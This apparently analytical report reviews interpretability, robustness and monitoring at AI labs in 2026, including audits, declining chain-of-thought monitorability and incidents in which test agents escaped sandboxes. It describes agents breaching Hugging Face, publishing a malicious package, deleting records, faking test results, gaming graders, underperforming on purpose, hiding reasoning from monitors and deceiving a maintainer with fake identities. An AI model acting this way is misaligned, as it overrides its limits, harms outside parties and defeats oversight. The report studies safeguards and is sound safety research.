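MultiMax helped with long inputs but was not enough on its own. The researchers also tested conversations with many turns, known jailbreaks and attackers who adapted to the probe. They found that performing well across these changes required varied training data as well as a suitable design. Pairing a probe with a language model that rechecks some of the cases gave the best accuracy for a given cost. Anthropic arrived at much the same setup for Claude, as the attack tests showed.

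Two companies arrived at this design separately, which is fairly good evidence that probes are practical at scale. But Google DeepMind measured accuracy on prepared test sets, so its results do not measure how much misuse the probes stop among real users.

### Reading activations before release

Anthropic now routinely uses interpretability measurements in its pre-release audits, up from a few experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 even though it misbehaved more often in tests when researchers suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. This result was a reason to trust the tests less, but it did not show that the model was too dangerous to release.

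In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to diagnose specific faults, including misreported tool calls and sudden switches into other languages. They examined five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language, and found that the autoencoders' descriptions referred to the new language well before the model wrote any of it. This was useful because it led the company to faulty training data that it could correct.

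Interpretability had a smaller part in the argument that Opus 4.6 was safe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model concludes that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low but not negligible". It bases this on several claims:

- Earlier, similar models had shown no warning signs of dangerous goals in wide use.
- The alignment assessment, which included interpretability along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, found no evidence of such goals.
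- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- Its limited ability to reason without writing, and to carry out long plans, would make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring.

Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient on its own. It describes the white-box work on its recent models as "limited". It planned to publish the full argument shortly after the launch.

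The white-box findings became more worrying with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as a striking leap in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6. In about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, its activations contained signs that it was considering whether it was being tested, though it did not write this. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the model reasoned internally during one training episode about how to hide its actions from the grader. It left this out of its written reasoning, so reading only the text would have missed it.

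Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also studied the effect of suppressing evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the 29% rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to remain confident in its overall assessment, but acknowledged that such awareness makes tests less reliable in principle.

Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. Such evidence can help an investigator distinguish a model that misunderstands a restriction, and may need a clearer instruction, from one that represents the restriction and breaks it anyway. The model's recognition is still inferred from its activations, so it remains uncertain.

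By the time of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a standard procedure for reviewing audit transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts, the figure cheema highlighted, scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, which means the interpretability readings linked that awareness to a choice the model made.

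The 43% figure excludes transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the recognition was not connected to anything it did, so the model may recognise tests more often than that. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the rate has risen.

cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one is being tested. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude permits awareness and encourages invariance. A release decision needs to know how much worse the model behaves when it thinks its actions are real. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tried to measure that difference, however imperfectly. The 43% doesn't, because the choice in question could be anything from behaving better to phrasing an answer differently.

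There is no public sign that any of these releases depended on an interpretability result. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, but in the Mythos 5.1 card it attributes the change to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

It is also unclear what measurement would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic bases its risk categories on overall impressions of a large amount of data, and asks what score would have triggered its next biology threshold. The same question applies to evaluation awareness, where it is unclear whether 60% would be acceptable if 43% is.

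### Less of the reasoning is written down

Companies have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which requires few resources and no theory of activations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough. Monitorability is how well someone can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

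Written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring if a model can solve problems without writing out the steps. A model may also be able to control what it writes, for example by leaving a subject out of its reasoning when told to, while still thinking the problem through. OpenAI measured both abilities as proxies for monitorability. Base models that predict text better could do more without writing, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

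OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. A company can't solve this simply by removing a faulty training step, because the causes are the ordinary ways of making models better.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, already described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, including significantly lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Forkast reports that the measure of control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly, doing more computation between written tokens.

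Outside safety researchers argued that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. Sify reports that Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

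These results are compatible because the adversarial tests measure what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, while the others measure what it tends to do. But a company wants a monitor because it isn't sure how a model tends to behave. Good behaviour in the other tests therefore only partly makes up for evasion in the adversarial ones, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested.

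The trend continued in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's summary that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He expects the method will soon have little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. His forecast may be too pessimistic, but it would be imprudent to design a safety case that fails if he is right.

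Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6 included the claim that the model could do little reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey has since given unwritten reasoning as a reason for changing the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. As that claim weakens for newer models, such arguments have to rely more on evidence from activations. But the audits of planted flaws showed that a probe can miss deception that is plainly affecting the model's answers.

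### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

OpenAI sought outside help with this problem. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Anthropic is a backer of Goodfire.

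The talks were about either an acquisition or a partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that neural networks are already legible. The possible price of more than $5 billion shows how much a leading developer might pay for better tools, but it is little evidence that the tools work.

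Goodfire has a more immediately practical product, probes that detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) described a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, which the probes detect. Probes suit reward hacking better than hidden goals because researchers can often check the task afterwards and label the cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a test by a customer or rival would be stronger evidence than its own.

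### Monitoring a developer's own agents

A developer's own staff often give a new model more access than any customer does. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other autonomous work inside the company before releasing it to a small group of customers. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company says that limits on the model's access are not enough on their own to rule out any of the dangers it considers, although the model had no permission to manage access controls.

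Anthropic therefore estimates separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attempt and monitoring would stop 90% of attempts. The chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. But a model that had hidden its aims from the audit might also be good at hiding them from the monitor. If monitoring stopped only half of such a model's attempts, the chance of harm would be 1%.

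Anthropic mostly monitors internal use offline, after the actions have taken place. Automated systems review the records, and staff respond to what they find. Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, and classifiers can block actions before they happen. AI systems also help review proposed code changes. IST reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent.

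Little of this appears to be anomaly detection in the strict sense, though monitoring during training comes closest. Anthropic monitored training for deceptive or "highly-surprising" actions and reported no clear instances except ones roughly aimed at completing the task. It did find that the model escalated its access when blocked.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this system. Before training, it checks the tasks for ways to cheat, but it has not measured how well the check works and knows that some faulty tasks got through. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered these errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but thought more capable models would need a higher standard. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the document to clarify that its attack test of the training monitor had covered one key component, not the whole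 system.

By August, Anthropic was more confident about containing some kinds of misalignment than others. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, when staff use the models internally, existing measures are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It rates them only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere. The monitoring therefore offers the least assurance in the case where the audit would have failed most badly, and the overall argument depends on that case being very improbable.

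OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of its staff's coding work. Sify reports that, across more than 54,000 tasks, Astra produced about half as many higher-severity flags for misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the result would be the same if both models misbehaved equally and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Checking the agents' actions independently of their reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

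### Estimating what the monitors miss

Published counts of alerts never include the cases a monitor missed, which a company cannot count directly. It can estimate them by inserting known bad runs and seeing how many the monitor catches, as an attack test does, or by comparing two different monitors. Suppose one monitor finds 40 harmful runs, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's cases, so a rough estimate of the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Together the monitors found 46, which suggests they missed about four.

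That estimate assumes the monitors fail independently. If both read the chain of thought, a model that leaves its plans out of the text could evade both, and the estimate would not reflect that risk.

Measuring how much harm a safeguard prevents is harder still, since no company gives a random half of its users an unguarded model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and different filters, but Anthropic vets the people who use Mythos, so a low rate of misuse there would not show that Fable's filters are unnecessary.

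Outside groups do some checks, but developers control much of what reaches the public. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, using API access and information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its own risk reports, Anthropic removes passages that it thinks could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets. It shows the full version to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the cuts are appropriate.

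Monitorability is better documented than most of these practices. OpenAI gives it almost 30 pages in the Astra system card, including an external evaluation by AISI. OpenAI has also added results to the cards of several older models and is releasing datasets and code for the tests. It promises to keep reporting the results as long as written reasoning remains an important layer of its safety strategy. If Astra's successors become too hard to monitor this way, that promise could lapse just when outsiders most need the results.

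## What incidents in 2026 showed

Companies can rarely see what their monitors miss, but some misses became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems, or tried to, during tests of their hacking ability. All three organizations had switched off the filters that block hacking, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. They then had only containment and monitoring to prevent harm.

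### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production workers (the processes that serve datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They had reached the internet through flaws in a shared store of software packages, and used login details that people had exposed online.

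OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so that they could fake a pass. Many tasks may have had no honest solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

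OpenAI had three warnings before the breach and two more signs of trouble after it:

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages through the store, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
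| 5 July | An alert after the store crashed led responders to a break-in with administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity in the research network | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the two cases the next day |

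The security tools raised alerts 14 days and 6 days before the breach. Responders read both alerts, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its staff's coding agents but had paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

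OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and then judged it on that same incident, which is still weaker evidence than a test on new cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, which matters when tens of thousands of agents are running. Future models may also reveal less in their written reasoning.

Alerting the security team also helps only if somebody stops the run. On 27 June, staff had two weeks' warning and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, a change that may matter as much as the new monitor.

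Other existing safeguards might have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

### What the three areas could have added

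Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any examination of the models' activations. METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR's researchers worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. The agreed scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

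Interpretability therefore contributed nothing to the published explanation of the largest incident. A probe for cheating might have flagged these agents early, but a person reading their reasoning could have done the same. Activations might have been more useful for checking the agents' records of their actions. METR found that agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but an investigator should not assume that an agent's records are accurate.

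This was an unusual case for adversarial robustness because the models were attacking the sandbox meant to contain them. Messages from other agents also easily diverted them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. This resembles prompt injection because text from an unverified source redirected the agents, although the senders were mostly copies of the same model. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist such messages.

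Anomaly detection might have given about two days' warning. The agents were supposed to get software from the store, but within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages there. A count of new entries per hour would probably have shown the change. The baseline would have needed careful choice, because agents had been leaving each other notes since May and a detector fitted in June could have learned to treat the notes as normal.

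### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company found three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

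All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Claude used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
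- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems near its target, then stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident, tried repeatedly to abandon the task and, when that failed, attacked outside systems.

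PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. But when Anthropic first reported the incidents on 30 July, neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the activity.

A very simple alarm would have been enough in these cases. Any outside connection from an environment that is supposed to be sealed is abnormal, so a detector doesn't have to learn what normal connections look like. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, so an alert at the first connection would have left plenty of time to stop the model before it published.

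### How interpretability changed the explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept writing that the systems it reached were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's statements. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

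Most of the evidence for this came from experiments that did not examine activations. Researchers showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to publishing the package, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route.

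Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, the tool that describes activations in sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of uncertainty in 11.6% of token positions in such passages, against 8.2% in matched passages. Both results suggest that the model wrote with more confidence than its activations represented.

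This evidence is weak because the autoencoder can produce false details and Anthropic gives no comparable control for the 19%. Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing", which could mean that the model was rationalising or just describe the argument it was writing. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. They support the revised account, but the replays alone would have cast doubt on the July explanation.

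Anthropic still puts the most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting such evidence. This is reasonable, but the July mistake came from trusting the written reasoning too much.

### Monitors tested afterwards

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. None of these monitors had been running during the tests.

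| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, applied only to the model's actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Classifier that blocks risky actions by coding agents | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning and actions | About 1% of actions flagged; probably missed | Caught, after the model wrote that it had caused harm | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
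| Offline monitor without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Nothing flagged | Not reported |

The cyber classifiers would have ended all three runs, but they would also have ended a harmless hacking exercise. They flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, while the models were still attacking their permitted targets. A monitor for such exercises has to distinguish permitted hacking from hacking outside the permitted targets, which is much harder than detecting hacking.

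The offline monitor failed to flag Mythos 5 because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor fixed this, but would have made it miss the internal research model, whose actions did not look harmful by themselves. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either version raises an alarm. That would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

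Anthropic says its newer monitors, built specifically to block sandbox escapes, reliably catch this behaviour. Like OpenAI's monitor, they were tested on known cases, and the next incident may look different.

### The incident at AISI

In late July, AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this time the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

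In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed the code and rejected it, according to an AISI statement quoted by Out-Law News. AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person, and that it knew of no resulting harm.

Anthropic planned to assess these transcripts separately, so its findings about biased reasoning come only from its own incidents. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in the other four incidents. In this case the model directed its deception at a person outside the test, so an explanation that fits the other four may not be enough.

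### Filters that failed silently

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes protective filters that stopped working without setting off an alarm. The company found out by other means.

A broken filter is easy to overlook because it sends no alerts, just like a working filter that nobody is attacking. On a busy product, however, a complete absence of alerts is suspicious, because a working filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic's probe-based system wrongly blocks about 0.05% of ordinary requests, or 50 in every 100,000. If a filter with that error rate blocks none of 100,000 requests, it has almost certainly failed. Counting blocks is a simple form of anomaly detection that requires no access to activations.

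This check would miss a partial failure. If 2% of traffic bypassed the filter, the expected number of blocks would fall only from 50 to 49. A company could find such gaps by regularly sending known harmful requests along every route to the model and checking that the filter stops them.

### Known methods and missing ones

| Case | Safeguards that were off or failed | What revealed or stopped it | Known measure that might have prevented or shortened it |
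|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Filters off; reasoning monitor not extended to these runs; sandbox breached | Hugging Face's own detection, then a security alert at OpenAI | Stopping the tests after the June or July alert |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Filters off; network isolation misconfigured | Searches of old records | Checking the isolation and alerting on outside connections |
| AISI's tests | Filters off; internet access allowed | A maintainer, in the worst case | Limiting what agents could do on outside sites |
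| Silent filter failures | Filters stopped working | Means other than an alarm | Regular test requests |

In every row, people already knew of a measure that would probably have helped. This judgement is partly hindsight, because it is easier to pick out the useful alert from the false alarms once an incident is over. Switching off the filters was a reasonable choice for these tests, but it made isolation and monitoring more important. In three of the four cases, isolation, monitoring or the response to them was inadequate.

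Developers lacked methods for building a monitor that the model's own reasoning could not mislead, and an audit that could anticipate the behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. OpenAI's sandbox also failed partly because of previously unknown software flaws. Such flaws are a reason to add layers of containment, but interpretability could not address them.

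A commentator in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* objects to describing the models' behaviour in these incidents as intentional. The commentator argues that people built flawed tests and rewarded models for getting around obstacles, and the models did what they had been optimised to do. The impossible tasks at OpenAI support this view. But models also behave differently in the same environment. Anthropic ran each model 150 times through a simulation of a similar exercise and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. Fixing the tests would remove some of the danger, but some of the rest comes from differences between the models.

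The incidents do not give a useful estimate of how often agents behave this way. Anthropic's first search found six runs among about 141,000, or one in 23,500. AISI's figure was one in 12, but its agents had internet access by design and it counted every unsanctioned action. Both figures come from hacking tests run with the filters off, so neither applies to ordinary customers. The public cases also leave out attacks that nobody noticed and those that a company chose not to disclose where no law required a report. They also exclude attempts that safeguards stopped, which a regulator would need to know about to judge how much protection the safeguards provide.

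## Surveys of experts, forecasts and counts of research

Nobody has measured how much harm the three areas prevent in real use. Expert opinion is a weak substitute, but it shows which lines of research specialists expect to succeed. Some of their expectations are now old enough to compare with test results.

### Research priorities in early 2025

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas from a list of 105 on importance and tractability, each from 1 to 5. The importance score is how strongly the specialists agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score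 is how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to rank. The table lists those on interpretability (broadly defined), resistance to attacks, and anomaly detection, with the number of raters in brackets.

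| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | | |
| Mechanistic understanding of how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 | 27 |
| Transparency (documentation, auditing tools) | 4.13 (8) | 3.63 (8) | 14.95 | 29 |
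| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Explainability | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 | 40 |
| How a model's internals develop during training | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.32 | 50 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| **Adversarial robustness** | | | | |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 | 36 |
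| Adversarial training for alignment | 3.80 (5) | 3.60 (5) | 13.68 | 42 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 | 51 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 | 52 |
| Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 | 65 |
| Preventing the theft of a model through queries | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 | 73 |
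| **Anomaly detection, as part of a security item** | | | | |
| Continuous monitoring and threat detection | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 | 33 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 14.20 | 34 |

Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first (21.25), followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related abilities (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13).

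The survey had no separate item for anomaly detection. The term appears only in the descriptions of the two security items, which are about catching intruders and disloyal insiders in the computer systems that hold the models. The survey therefore doesn't show what specialists thought of using anomaly detection to catch a misbehaving model. The closest item is the monitoring of agents, which could include anomaly detection.

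The exact ranks deserve little weight. About one in ten of the 515 people invited took part, and only four rated defences against jailbreaks. If a fifth person had given them top marks on both questions, they would have risen from 51st to 32nd. Different people also rated different fields, so a gap between interpretability and robustness could mean only that one group marked more generously.

Comparisons within a field are safer. The specialists who rated interpretability largely agreed that validating and applying its methods was worthwhile, but they were sharply divided over feature and circuit analysis. Given the published mean and variance for that item, at least two of its seven raters must have given it the top score for importance, and at least one must have given it the lowest. Most invitations went to researchers who had published papers in the listed areas, so bias against interpretability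 probably does not explain the low average.

Later results fit that scepticism fairly well. Google DeepMind published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding features, in the month the survey closed. The support for monitoring agents also looks well judged after the incidents of 2026, when developers had useful monitors but did not run them on the tests that went wrong.

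The specialists may have been too optimistic about uncovering hidden abilities, including those of models that underperform on purpose. More of them rated this item than any other, and the 16 who did agreed closely on a high tractability score of 4.25. Yet the auditors in AISI's sandbagging game failed to classify most of the models correctly, even after they were allowed to train the models. This failure shows that the problem remains unsolved, but progress is still possible. One respondent had warned that finding abilities nobody suspects could be much harder than checking for suspected ones.

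Defences against jailbreaks have improved more than their tractability score of 3.25 might suggest. The time AISI's experts needed to break leading safeguards against biological misuse rose about fortyfold between systems released six months apart. The survey asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, so this result doesn't quite contradict it. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for this work, so a small grant might add little. For the same reason, a low promise score is a poor argument against requiring companies to have such defences.

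O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that mechanistic understanding of reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge scored much higher on importance than on tractability. They think both areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

### How much risk would remain

In a larger study, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the risks themselves (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

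For each risk they knew about, experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds further measures specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

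| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts thought such efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment by a little under half. The estimated chance also stayed above 10% for environmental harm and for unemployment with inequality, and it was at least 5% for all 24 risks. The risks overlap, so these percentages can't be added together.

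The study does not isolate interpretability, adversarial robustness or anomaly detection. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario vague because a more specific one might have anchored people on figures whose practical meaning was unclear. Experts could therefore have had very different mitigations in mind, such as better filters or an international treaty, when they answered. The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work, and some of the remaining risk, such as concentration of power, has little to do with technical safeguards.

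The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although their definition of catastrophe was far stricter (800 million deaths in one case). A 12% chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study also covers large enough financial losses, not only a million deaths.

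The experts also answered before the agents' attacks on real systems in 2026. Those attacks might have made them more worried about dangerous capabilities, or more hopeful about mitigations that developers had neglected to use. The study is reasonable evidence that experts expected ordinary efforts to leave a serious risk, but a regulator can't use it to credit any one technique with part of the reduction.

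### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would show whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and where it is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

This was a company's goal, and Amodei's forecast was more cautious. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He set the earlier goal because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and considered it unacceptable to deploy such systems while knowing nothing about how they work.

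By December 2026, Anthropic had made interpretability a regular part of its audits but had not shown that interpretability reliably finds most problems. Anthropic's goals in May included alignment assessments by 1 October that would incorporate interpretability findings, with exercises on deliberately misaligned models to check its methods. On 19 October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards. It had done less testing with misaligned models than it originally intended, and it retired the goal in its current form while considering which alignment goals are most useful.

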